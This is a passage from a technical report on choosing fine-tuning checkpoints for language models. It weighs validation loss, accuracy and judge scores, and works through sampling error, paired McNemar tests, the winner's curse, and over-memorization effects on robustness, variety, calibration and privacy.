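"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with good responses. Validation loss rose after one epoch, but further training improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. The final supervised model was therefore chosen by its reward-model score on the validation set. The human ratings are the better evidence that loss was misleading, because the reward model could have scored the longer-trained models higher for qualities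 that people do not value.

A reward model also reflects the instructions its labellers received. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of other aims, but for the final evaluation they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A checkpoint that complied with a harmful request might therefore have scored well during selection and badly in the final evaluation.

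In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs, then picked a checkpoint from between epochs 5 and 10 by reading responses to 50 held-out prompts. They wrote the prompts themselves, without reference answers, so they could not compute a loss on them.

Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. As training went on, perplexity rose, and so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's responses. This suggests that loss can get worse while judged quality improves in the same run. But only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, and the researchers wrote 200 others in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. A model that moved towards that style could become worse at predicting Stack Exchange posts without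 becoming worse at anything its developers cared about. Perplexity on reference answers in the assistant style might have risen less.

Later work has replaced the human reader with a larger validation set or an automatic judge. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models for several epochs on synthetic instructions and chose checkpoints by their performance on 100 held-out questions. They also found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best. But with 100 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so such a criterion can easily misrank neighbouring checkpoints.

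The judge's settings can also matter. Kaur and colleagues report win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, with and without a correction for the judge's length bias. Without the correction, a Mistral model trained on 2,000 examples had a win rate of 40.83%, against 40.74% for one trained on 4,000. With the correction, the order reversed, at 36.18% and 36.70%. Both differences are too small to show which model is better, but a developer who selects by the highest score would still choose based on them.

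### When lower loss does mean better answers

O'Neill and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for validation loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on their four commercial datasets for one epoch per run, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning and varying the learning rate and batch size. An automatic evaluation built for each customer's task graded the answers to 200 test prompts. The researchers excluded four of the 224 runs because they produced text that did not stop, leaving 220.

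Within each combination of model and training method, runs with lower loss tended to have higher judged quality. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the runs from lowest to highest loss also ranks them from best to worst quality.

These datasets are unusually favourable to selection by validation loss, because their developers had revised every training answer until it passed the evaluation that later graded the models. A model that gives such answers high probability should also tend to write answers that pass. Ordinary reference answers, such as the forum posts in *LIMA*, have not been revised to pass the judge's evaluation.

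The results also don't show which checkpoint of a run to keep, because O'Neill and colleagues compared the end points of separate runs. They tried a wide range of learning rates, and some of the correlation may come from separating badly tuned runs from good ones. Where the runs had similar losses, the relationship could disappear. For full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on two of the datasets, eight runs covered only a narrow range of losses, and the rank correlation was +0.13, slightly in the wrong direction. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run often have similar losses too.

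Loss was a poorer guide when the researchers compared different families of models. Among nine Qwen and Llama models tested before any fine-tuning, lower loss went with higher scores within each family, but the correlation over all nine was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had both lower losses and lower scores than Qwen models of similar size. One possible reason is that the families divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, its loss per token is 2.8 when the word is one token, but 1.4 when it is two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Checkpoints from one run don't have this problem because they all divide text the same way.

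Studies that vary the number of epochs disagree about whether models keep improving after validation loss starts to rise. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that models' scores after supervised fine-tuning kept improving with more epochs while validation loss rose, much as Ouyang and colleagues had found. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, loss rose after about two epochs and judged quality did not improve. The difference may come from the tasks, since the training answers in O'Neill and colleagues' study already met the judge's standard, and a model that imitated them well had less to gain from further training.

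Direct evidence supports selecting by loss within a run, but it comes from pretraining. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, trained small models on a mixture of Arabic and English. In each of about 700 runs, they compared the checkpoint with the lowest loss on Arabic text with the checkpoint that was most accurate on an Arabic version of ARC Easy, a science test. The median difference in accuracy was only 0.21 percentage points. The two checkpoints' accuracies had a correlation of 0.97 across runs, but this could be high even if selecting by loss gave a mediocre checkpoint every time, because good runs have higher accuracies than bad ones under either criterion.

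The small median difference is better evidence, though many of these models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a bad choice of checkpoint could not lower accuracy much. Loss may also be less reliable in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretraining text is broad, and no single passage has to represent all the valid answers to a question. A fine-tuning validation set may contain a few hundred reference answers in one style, and a model can move away from that style and still answer correctly.

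## How much of the difference between checkpoints is sampling error

Selection criteria can also disagree by chance. Each one ranks the checkpoints on a limited number of validation questions, and a different set of similar questions might change the ranking, even if all the checkpoints were equally good. It therefore helps to know how large a difference between checkpoints chance alone can produce.

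### The margin of error of one score

If a checkpoint answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an eval's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool. About 95% of the time, the two scores lie within 1.96 standard errors of each other. For an accuracy near 50%, that margin is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

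The formula assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller allowed for this and got a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) tested models on 6,975 pairs of a patient and a clinical trial, but the pairs came from only 50 synthetic patients. At 81% accuracy, the simple formula would give a margin of 0.9 points, while resampling whole patients gave about 3 points.

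The formula also needs a reasonably large test. *Position* (2025) argues against using it on fewer than a few hundred questions. It fails, for example, when a model refuses all of 100 harmful prompts, because p is then 1 and the standard error comes out as zero. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, used the Wilson interval instead for this case and reported a range of 96% to 100%.

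### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

If two checkpoints answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is about 1.4 times the standard error of one score when the two standard errors are equal.

Checkpoints from one run normally answer the same questions, so a developer can use a paired comparison, which looks at each question separately. Questions that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, and only the flips matter. With G gains and L losses among N questions, the difference is again (G − L)/N, and its standard error is

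SE = √(G + L − (G − L)²/N)/N.

In Zhang and Fan's comparison of an original and a fine-tuned model, 49 of 1,359 answers changed for the better and 50 for the worse. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 1.4 points either way when the answers are paired, but would be 3.4 points if the scores were treated as independent.

The exact McNemar test compares two checkpoints using only the answers that flip between right and wrong. If the checkpoints are equally good, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the test treats each flip as a fair coin toss. Suppose 60 of 500 answers flip, 36 from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. The later checkpoint scores 2.4 points higher, but 60 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 16% of the time, so the higher score is weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better.

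The table gives 95% margins in percentage points for accuracies near 50%. The last column assumes that a tenth of the answers flip.

| Questions | One score | Difference, separate questions | Difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16.3 | 23.1 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A difference must be larger than its margin for a test to detect it reliably. In Miller's example, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 969 questions. If a tenth of the answers flip, the same chance requires about 870 questions for a 3-point difference and 7,800 for a 1-point difference. Many gaps between checkpoints in earlier sections were close to one point, but GSM8K has only 1,319 questions.

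Sampling several answers to each question helps when much of the noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers cannot remove the error that comes from having only 198 questions.

### Why the best of many checkpoints looks too good

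So far the two checkpoints were fixed in advance. A developer who picks the highest score out of ten or thirty tends to pick a checkpoint that was lucky on those questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Suppose that the candidates' true accuracies vary with standard deviation s, and that independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation e is added to each score. Then, on average,

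apparent lead of the winner = κ√(s² + e²)

real lead of the winner = κs²/√(s² + e²),

where both leads are over the average candidate. The factor κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, with K the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 1.77 for 16.

If ten checkpoints are scored on 305 validation questions and any two of them differ on a tenth of the answers, the noise e is about 1.3 points. Even if the checkpoints are equally good, the top-scoring checkpoint will appear 2.0 points better than average. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it will appear 2.1 points better but really be 0.3 points better. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it will appear 3.7 points better and really be 2.6 points better. The top score is therefore most misleading when the candidates are nearly tied, as they usually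 are late in a fine-tuning run.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated experiments, where the bias was largest with small samples and near-ties. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on another removed nearly all of the bias, but left a smaller sample for each step.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice, on prompts instead of checkpoints. Qwen models repeatedly wrote four new versions of their own instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on those questions was inflated by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Choosing a checkpoint once should inflate the score less, because the developer does not reuse the questions round after round. Neighbouring checkpoints also get many of the same questions right by luck, so ten of them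 give fewer than ten independent chances of a lucky score.

### What selection gained in 75 training runs

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much of the difference between fine-tuning checkpoints is usable. They evaluated 1,038 checkpoints from 75 runs. The runs used seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and instruction-tuned versions of some of them. The tasks were school maths, competition maths and commonsense questions.

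Chance could account for a good part of the median 3.5-point gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints. A typical GSM8K run had 11 checkpoints. If they were all equally good and any two differed on 10% to 20% of the answers, the best and worst would still be about 2 to 3 points apart. This is only a rough estimate, because the true share of differing answers is unknown and some early checkpoints are probably worse because they have had little training.

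To find out how much a developer can gain by selecting, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation questions and scored them on separate test questions. Let A(criterion, n) be the average test accuracy of the checkpoint that a criterion selects using n validation examples. They define three gains:

- Gain from more data: A(criterion, full set) − A(criterion, 32).
- Gain over loss: A(criterion, full set) − A(validation loss, full set).
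- Gain over the final checkpoint: A(criterion, full set) − A(final).

The main analysis used 60 maths runs in 19 configurations, each a combination of model, task and training setup, usually run with three seeds. The full validation set had 305 to 313 examples. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling whole configurations.

| Gain (maths runs) | Selecting by accuracy | Selecting by checkpoint agreement | Selecting by validation loss |
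|---|---|---|---|
| From more data | +0.32 [+0.10, +0.56] | +0.29 [+0.11, +0.50] | +0.05 [−0.05, +0.14] |
| Over loss | +0.71 [+0.25, +1.22] | +0.85 [+0.36, +1.40] | – |
| Over the final checkpoint | +0.01 [−0.33, +0.35] | +0.15 [−0.08, +0.37] | −0.70 [−1.37, −0.09] |

Nearly all of accuracy's advantage over loss comes from loss being a poor criterion here, since keeping the final checkpoint did just as well as selecting by accuracy on average, with no validation. Comparing only accuracy and loss would therefore make selecting by accuracy look effective. The interval for the 0.76-point deficit of loss over all 75 runs, which included commonsense tasks, also excludes zero [−1.32, −0.22]. The deficit was still 0.57 points [−1.15, −0.04] when the researchers kept only every fourth checkpoint and the last.

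A developer with one run would probably not notice a 0.76-point drop in accuracy, because the margin of error for a paired comparison on GSM8K is about 1.7 points if a tenth of the answers flip. Chang and colleagues could detect the drop from selecting by loss only because they averaged over dozens of runs. This supports the claim that a selection criterion can change a model unnoticed, but so far only for accuracy, not behaviour.

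The split-half test of same-item optimism described earlier used 200 random splits of each run. The most accurate checkpoint's lead over the final one was 1.29 points larger on the half used for selection than on the other half [+1.01, +1.59], which was almost all of its apparent gain. For checkpoint agreement, the difference between halves was smaller, at 0.31 points. Agreement doesn't use the correct answers, but the most common answer is often correct, so a checkpoint that is lucky on some questions will tend to agree with the others on them.

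These maths results came from reanalysing existing runs. Chang and colleagues also ran a replication on commonsense questions, with 12 new runs. They fixed the procedure before training and the choice of checkpoints before looking at the 4,000 test questions. With 1,024 validation questions, selecting by accuracy beat selecting by loss by 1.05 points [+0.47, +1.39], but beat the final checkpoint by only 0.09 [−0.06, +0.22]. Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to 1,024 improved selection by accuracy by 0.87 points [+0.55, +1.32]. The pattern was the same as in maths, although the 12 runs covered only two base models with two LoRA ranks each.

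Two checkpoints, or two criteria, can differ even when the interval for their difference includes zero. The maths interval is −0.33 to +0.35, so an average difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely in runs like these. That would be reasonable evidence of equivalence for a developer who had decided beforehand that anything under half a point was unimportant. Chang and colleagues set no such limit and call the comparison unresolved. In a further test on 12 GSM8K runs, with 1,024 validation questions, the gain over the final checkpoint was 0.35 points [−0.36, +1.34], which is compatible with no gain or a gain of more than a point.

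An average difference near zero can also result from gains in some settings and losses in others. Selecting by accuracy did better than keeping the final checkpoint in 9 of the 19 maths configurations and worse in 10. The direction of these differences could be mostly noise, since each configuration usually had only three runs.

The study covers models of up to 14 billion parameters and datasets of about 3,000 examples, most of them maths. Most runs made about three passes through the data, and the learning rate fell steadily towards the end, which probably favours the final checkpoint. Keeping the last checkpoint might work less well in a longer run or one with a constant learning rate. This report's opening example, in which the criteria picked epochs 2 and 9, came from a ten-epoch run.

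### Small evaluations that reordered checkpoints

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a team that at first compared checkpoints on too few questions. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool, and initially tested checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two tests of factual knowledge. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some nearby checkpoints changed places in the ranking.

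Falls of 11 and 7 points are unsurprising. Both are within the 16-point margin for 36 questions, and the best-of-many effect predicts a fall for a checkpoint chosen for its high scores. The version of the training recipe that looked best on the small tests still ranked first on the larger ones, so the small tests had some use in telling apart versions that differed more.

With 500 questions, the margin of error for one checkpoint's score is 4.4 points, and Verma concludes from this that 500 questions can resolve a 5-point difference. If two checkpoints were tested on separate sets of 500 questions, the margin for the difference between their scores would be 6.2 points. If both checkpoints answer the same questions, the conclusion holds as long as fewer than about a third of the answers change between right and wrong.

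The team also got overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1% from two evaluations of the same version, each with 500 questions per dataset. This 7.7-point gap would be too large to be sampling error even on a single set of 500 questions. Verma lists possible causes, including how answers were extracted from the model's text and how the search tool was described, but had not identified the right one. If a developer changes the evaluation between two checkpoints, that change could easily affect the scores more than any real difference between the checkpoints.

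Variation between seeds matters when the claim is about a training recipe. Verma calculates that, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, it takes about 16 runs of each recipe to show a 5-point advantage and about 99 to show a 2-point advantage. A comparison of selection criteria needs fewer runs, because both criteria choose from the same run and much of the variation between seeds cancels. This let Chang and colleagues detect an average difference of 0.71 points with 60 runs.

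### Movement between neighbouring checkpoints

Even with unlimited test questions, scores would vary from one checkpoint to the next, because each update changes the weights and, with them, some of the answers. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracks seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores improved overall but fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints on every type of task except translation. The models' answers to many questions switched back and forth between right and wrong until late in training, and larger models were not consistently more stable.

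Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the overall score had a mean of 47.7% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On multiple-choice questions alone, the mean was 50.7% and the standard deviation 2.9 points. Changes on different tasks partly cancelled in the average, so a developer watching only the overall score would have greatly underestimated how much the model's performance varied on some tasks. A little of the variation may be gradual improvement, since the standard deviation does not separate improvement from random fluctuation.

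In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate changes in the weights from noise in the measurement. They checked how often later checkpoints in one pretraining run outscored earlier ones. On MATH, this happened in only about 54% of pairs, barely above chance. When they averaged the weights of the last four checkpoints at each point (a method discussed in a later section), the figure rose to about 70% on the same questions, which suggests that much of the instability came from the weights. On MMLU, however, averaging lowered the figure slightly.

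*Signal and Noise* (2025) found that, in pretraining, benchmarks whose scores moved a lot over the last few checkpoints of a run also tended to vary a lot between runs with different initial weights (R² = 0.82) or a different order of data (R² = 0.86). A developer with only one run could therefore use its last few checkpoints to estimate this kind of variation and see which scores are unstable. It is uncertain whether this works in fine-tuning, where the learning rate often falls almost to zero by the end. The last few checkpoints may then be nearly identical even if another seed would have produced a quite different model.

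### Behavioural tests often have fewer items

A difference in refusals or bias needs the same paired test as a difference in accuracy, and the benchmarks are often small. XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, has 250 prompts, and StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, has 313. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimates from a chart that o1 handled 232 XSTest prompts correctly and Claude 222. It concludes that the two public benchmarks alone could not support the claim that o1 was better at both answering safe requests and refusing harmful ones, although larger internal tests did support it.

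On XSTest, the difference is 4.0 points, or 10 prompts, which is within the margin of about 5.1 points calculated by treating the scores as independent. The difference could still be statistically significant in a paired test, but by the exact McNemar test, that would be true only if the models differed on no more than 20 prompts. The published totals do not show how many prompts they differed on, which is a good reason to keep the individual answers of every checkpoint. *SomaliBench Eval* shows that the paired test is easy to apply to refusals. It matched 100 prompts across two languages and counted those that a model refused in only one. A developer could compare two checkpoints in the same way.

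Rare behaviour is harder to measure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 and another that does so half as often. On the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, the chance of seeing no harmful output is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a perfect score barely distinguishes the models. If both rates were ten times as high, the chances would be 0.5% and 7%, and a perfect score would be much better evidence that a model was the safer of the two.

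Some measures also use only part of the test. If a checkpoint answers 95% of 500 ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, it makes 25 errors, and the share of those errors that follow the stereotype has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

The best-of-many effect occurs again when a developer compares checkpoints on many behaviours. With ten independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, two checkpoints that behave identically have about a 40% chance of showing at least one statistically significant difference. A developer who picks out the largest of ten differences should therefore test it again on new prompts before relying on it.

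The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that nothing changed. Suppose two checkpoints refuse equally often on 250 prompts, but each refuses 13 that the other answers. The margin of error is 4.0 points either way, so the true refusal rate could still have moved by three points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that limit. It also compares two samples of answers from the same model to check that the method doesn't report a difference where none exists.

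## Equal accuracy on maths problems, different robustness and generalisation

Ruan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether checkpoints with matching accuracy behave differently. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for ten epochs on MetaMathQA (by default its first 100,000 examples, or about 780 steps per epoch) and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 of one run. The later checkpoint scored 0.8 points higher on GSM8K (about 11 of 1,319 questions) and 0.1 points higher on MATH. But its perplexity on the GSM8K reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high, so its loss per token was higher by roughly ln 4.5, or 1.5.

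| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH accuracy | 28.8% | 28.9% |
| Validation accuracy | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy, five benchmarks | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Variety of meaning (higher is more varied) | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
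| Success of the strongest privacy attack (50 is guessing) | 65.0 | 75.5 |

The later checkpoint did worse on every behavioural measure. The paper reports no error bars or repeated seeds for these comparisons, so a small gap could be due to chance.

### Unfamiliar problems

The out-of-distribution results differ between two versions of the paper. The table above uses the version with five benchmarks. The epoch-3 checkpoint did better on all five, by 5.0 points on TabMWP (questions about tables), 2.1 on SVAMP, 1.6 on ASDiv, 1.3 on GSM-Hard and 0.5 on MAWPS. The other version has six benchmarks, with averages of 60.2% at epoch 3 and 58.1% at epoch 10. Accuracy on MMLU-STEM, the science and maths part of MMLU, fell from 17.9% to 12.0%, while the score on another benchmark, Minerva, rose.

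The average gap is 2.1 points in both versions, and a single benchmark accounts for nearly half of it each time. The gap shrinks to 1.4 points without TabMWP in the first version, and to about 1.3 without MMLU-STEM in the second. The MMLU-STEM result is also hard to interpret because both checkpoints scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Many of their answers were probably in a format the scoring program did not recognise, so the fall may reflect answer format more than knowledge.

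The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each out-of-distribution test. If each of the five had 1,000, the TabMWP gap would be well beyond sampling error. The SVAMP gap would exceed sampling error only if fewer than about 11% of answers flipped between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the other, and the other three gaps would probably fall within it. The average gap is more reliable, since 5,000 questions would give a margin of error of 0.9 points if a tenth of the answers flipped and 1.2 if a fifth did. So the two checkpoints probably differ on these five benchmarks overall. It is less certain that the later one would do worse on another unfamiliar benchmark, because the gaps vary so much across these five.

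### An added opening sentence

The robustness test described earlier used four openings that resemble the way a model might begin its own solution, such as a sentence proposing to work through the problem step by step. The openings lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points for the epoch-3 checkpoint and by 4.0 points for the epoch-10 checkpoint.

With an opening sentence added, the earlier checkpoint was ahead by 1.1 to 2.0 points, depending on the sentence. The paired margin of error on GSM8K is 1.7 to 2.4 points if between a tenth and a fifth of the answers are right at one checkpoint and wrong at the other, so none of the four gaps is clearly larger than chance would explain. Averaging the gaps reduces the margin only a little, because all four tests use the same 1,319 problems. The earlier checkpoint's lead in all four tests is some evidence of a real difference, but weaker than the evidence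 from the unfamiliar problems.

Ruan and colleagues argue that a model that fails when given such an opening is probably just reproducing a training response. That may be true of some problems but can't be true of most, since the later checkpoint still solved 72.4% of them.

### Variety, confidence and privacy

The loss of variety is better supported. Ruan and colleagues sampled several solutions to each GSM8K problem from both checkpoints. With three or more attempts, the epoch-3 checkpoint was more likely to solve a problem at least once, and it also did better when a reward model picked the best attempt. More random sampling did not close the gap in the reward-model results.

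They then measured variety on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They calculated variety in meaning as one minus the average similarity between answers, based on numerical representations of the text. This variety fell by 28% to 51% in all six cases, which is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. However, the comparison doesn't list accuracies, so the extra pairs of checkpoints may not match in accuracy as closely as the original pair.

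A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

For example, a model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time has an error of 0.20. The later checkpoint's error was 0.204, and its confidence was above 0.9 on most answers. However, Ruan and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a solution, not as the model's estimate of how likely its final answer is to be right. A long solution can consist almost entirely of probable tokens and still contain a mistake that makes the answer wrong. The later checkpoint therefore assigned higher probability to the tokens it wrote without being more accurate, but it might express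 a different level of confidence if a user asked how sure it was.

Ruan and colleagues tested privacy with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given example was in the training data. They ran four attacks on 500 training examples and 500 unseen ones, and scored each attack by the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random unseen one. The scores were between 55.0% and 65.0% at epoch 3 and between 65.5% and 75.5% at epoch 10. Each attack's score rose by more than ten points, roughly twice the margin of error for a test of this size. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen examples, the strongest attack identified 14.2% of the training examples at epoch 3 and 26.4% at epoch 10. This increase matters to a developer who fine-tunes on private records, because an accuracy score would not show it.

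### Over-memorization

Ruan and colleagues distinguish over-memorization from ordinary overfitting, in which test accuracy falls as well. They attribute it to the training loss. If p(j) is the probability of token j and z(j) is the raw score from which the model computes it, the gradient of the loss is

p(j) − 1 for the reference token, and p(j) for every other token.

Training moves each token's score against its gradient, which raises the reference token's score and lowers all the others, including those of tokens that begin an equally valid solution. After many passes through the same examples, the model assigns nearly all its probability to one solution. In their analysis, largely the same tokens had high perplexity before and after over-memorization, but their perplexities were far higher afterwards.

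The paper describes the alternatives as decaying exponentially, but their decline should slow as they become rare, because the gradient on each alternative is proportional to its probability. The general account still fits the loss of variety and the higher confidence well, since both follow directly from concentrating probability on fewer solutions.

The effect depends on how much training the model gets. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the rate in the main comparison, the model did not memorise its training data within ten epochs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate used in the earlier 20-epoch run, perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs. With full fine-tuning, perplexity was already rising around epoch 3. Ruan and colleagues also saw the effect with 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 training examples, and found it stronger in a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than in smaller ones.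 Developers therefore can't treat ten epochs as a threshold for other training recipes.

They found something similar on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judged open-ended answers. Perplexity was lowest at epoch 1, when the model's win rate was 5.9%. By epoch 6 perplexity had more than doubled, and the win rate was 11.6%. Selecting by perplexity would have avoided over-memorization there, but the selected model's win rate would have been about half that of the epoch 6 model.

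### What the selection criteria chose

The behavioural tests did not compare checkpoints the criteria had selected. In a separate comparison at the same learning rate, Ruan and colleagues recorded which epochs the criteria would choose. In-distribution accuracy is the average of the GSM8K and MATH scores, and both accuracies are percentages.

| Method and criterion | Epoch | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
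|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, validation perplexity | 2 | 51.70 | 70.56 |
| LoRA, validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00 | 67.88 |
| LoRA, best out-of-distribution score | 1 | 51.25 | 71.32 |
| PiSSA, validation perplexity | 2 | 48.45 | 65.46 |
| PiSSA, validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40 | 65.52 |
| PiSSA, best out-of-distribution score | 1 | 48.55 | 68.04 |

Accuracy scores would barely reveal a switch between the LoRA checkpoints from epochs 2 and 9. Their in-distribution scores differ by 1.3 points, which is near the limit of what sampling error could explain, and their out-of-distribution scores differ by 2.7, which is probably beyond it. But nobody tested these two checkpoints for robustness, variety, calibration or privacy. Epoch 9 probably resembles epoch 10, because the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak by then. Epoch 2 is less certain to resemble epoch 3, because the weights were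 still changing quickly.

The out-of-distribution averages in this table can be compared with the five-benchmark averages for epochs 3 and 10, but not with the six-benchmark ones. Together they show a fall from 71.3% at epoch 1 to 70.6%, 69.6%, 67.9% and 67.5% at epochs 2, 3, 9 and 10. The decline had therefore begun by epoch 2, when validation perplexity was lowest. With PiSSA, the whole fall came between epochs 1 and 2, and eight more epochs made no difference. Perplexity rose only after these early losses, so its rise can't explain them. The epoch-1 scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose that epoch for its score on these same benchmarks. Even so, over-memorization seems to explain the loss of variety better than it explains the weaker performance on unfamiliar problems.

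The validation set probably also contained many rewritten versions of training questions. MetaMathQA includes many versions of each source question, and Ruan and colleagues don't describe keeping all versions of a question in the same set. This overlap would explain why validation accuracy rose by 8.4 points between epochs 3 and 10 while GSM8K accuracy rose by only 0.8. The criterion may have favoured late checkpoints partly because it rewarded memorisation.

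With a cleaner validation set, accuracy might have been nearly flat after epoch 3. The average of GSM8K and MATH was 52.2% at epoch 3, 53.0% at epoch 9 and about 52.7% at epoch 10, so epoch 9 could easily have scored highest by chance.

### Later studies

Other groups have tested parts of this result, although none of the studies below repeats the comparison between selected checkpoints over several seeds.

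The loss of variety has the best independent support. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained small Gemma and Qwen models for ten epochs on 30,000 MetaMath examples and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt kept rising during training, but the chance of solving it at least once in 4 or 32 attempts peaked much earlier, and the solutions converged on a single line of reasoning. The effect was milder in a larger Qwen model trained on a broader collection of reasoning problems, where the success rate over many attempts kept improving, but more slowly.

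*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that models trained to play games lose variety in their moves early in training. In most of the games, variety fell by more than the gain in accuracy explains. Some loss is expected, because a model that finds the best move more often plays fewer of the others.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern to Ruan and colleagues on unfamiliar problems, in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. They trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then fell, while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. Loss under the old rule also kept falling, so selecting by validation loss or accuracy under the old rule would have missed the early peak.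 *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same divergence, but it is an earlier report with the same lead author, so it adds little independent support.

The card game is an extreme test, because the new rule contradicts what the model learned. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on a public maths-reasoning dataset and tested it on six broader benchmarks. The average fell from 55.3% at its best checkpoint to 51.1% at the end of the run. About 85% of that fall came from the tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and safety. The other three, which test knowledge and reasoning, each fell by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. One of them is MMLU-Pro, where all the scores are multiples of 1/70, so the fall may reflect a single question. Choosing the best checkpoint by its average on these same six benchmarks also exaggerates the overall fall.

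Some studies point the other way. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* found that models which had memorised more of their training puzzles also solved more new ones and coped relatively well with altered puzzles. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions, keeping the number of updates fixed and varying how often each example was repeated. Going from 1 epoch to 32 raised Olmo3-7B's average accuracy from 17.2% to 38.8%, although it also raised validation loss. The share of problems solved at least once in several attempts rose from 40.1% to 73.7%, whereas a loss of variety would be expected to lower it.

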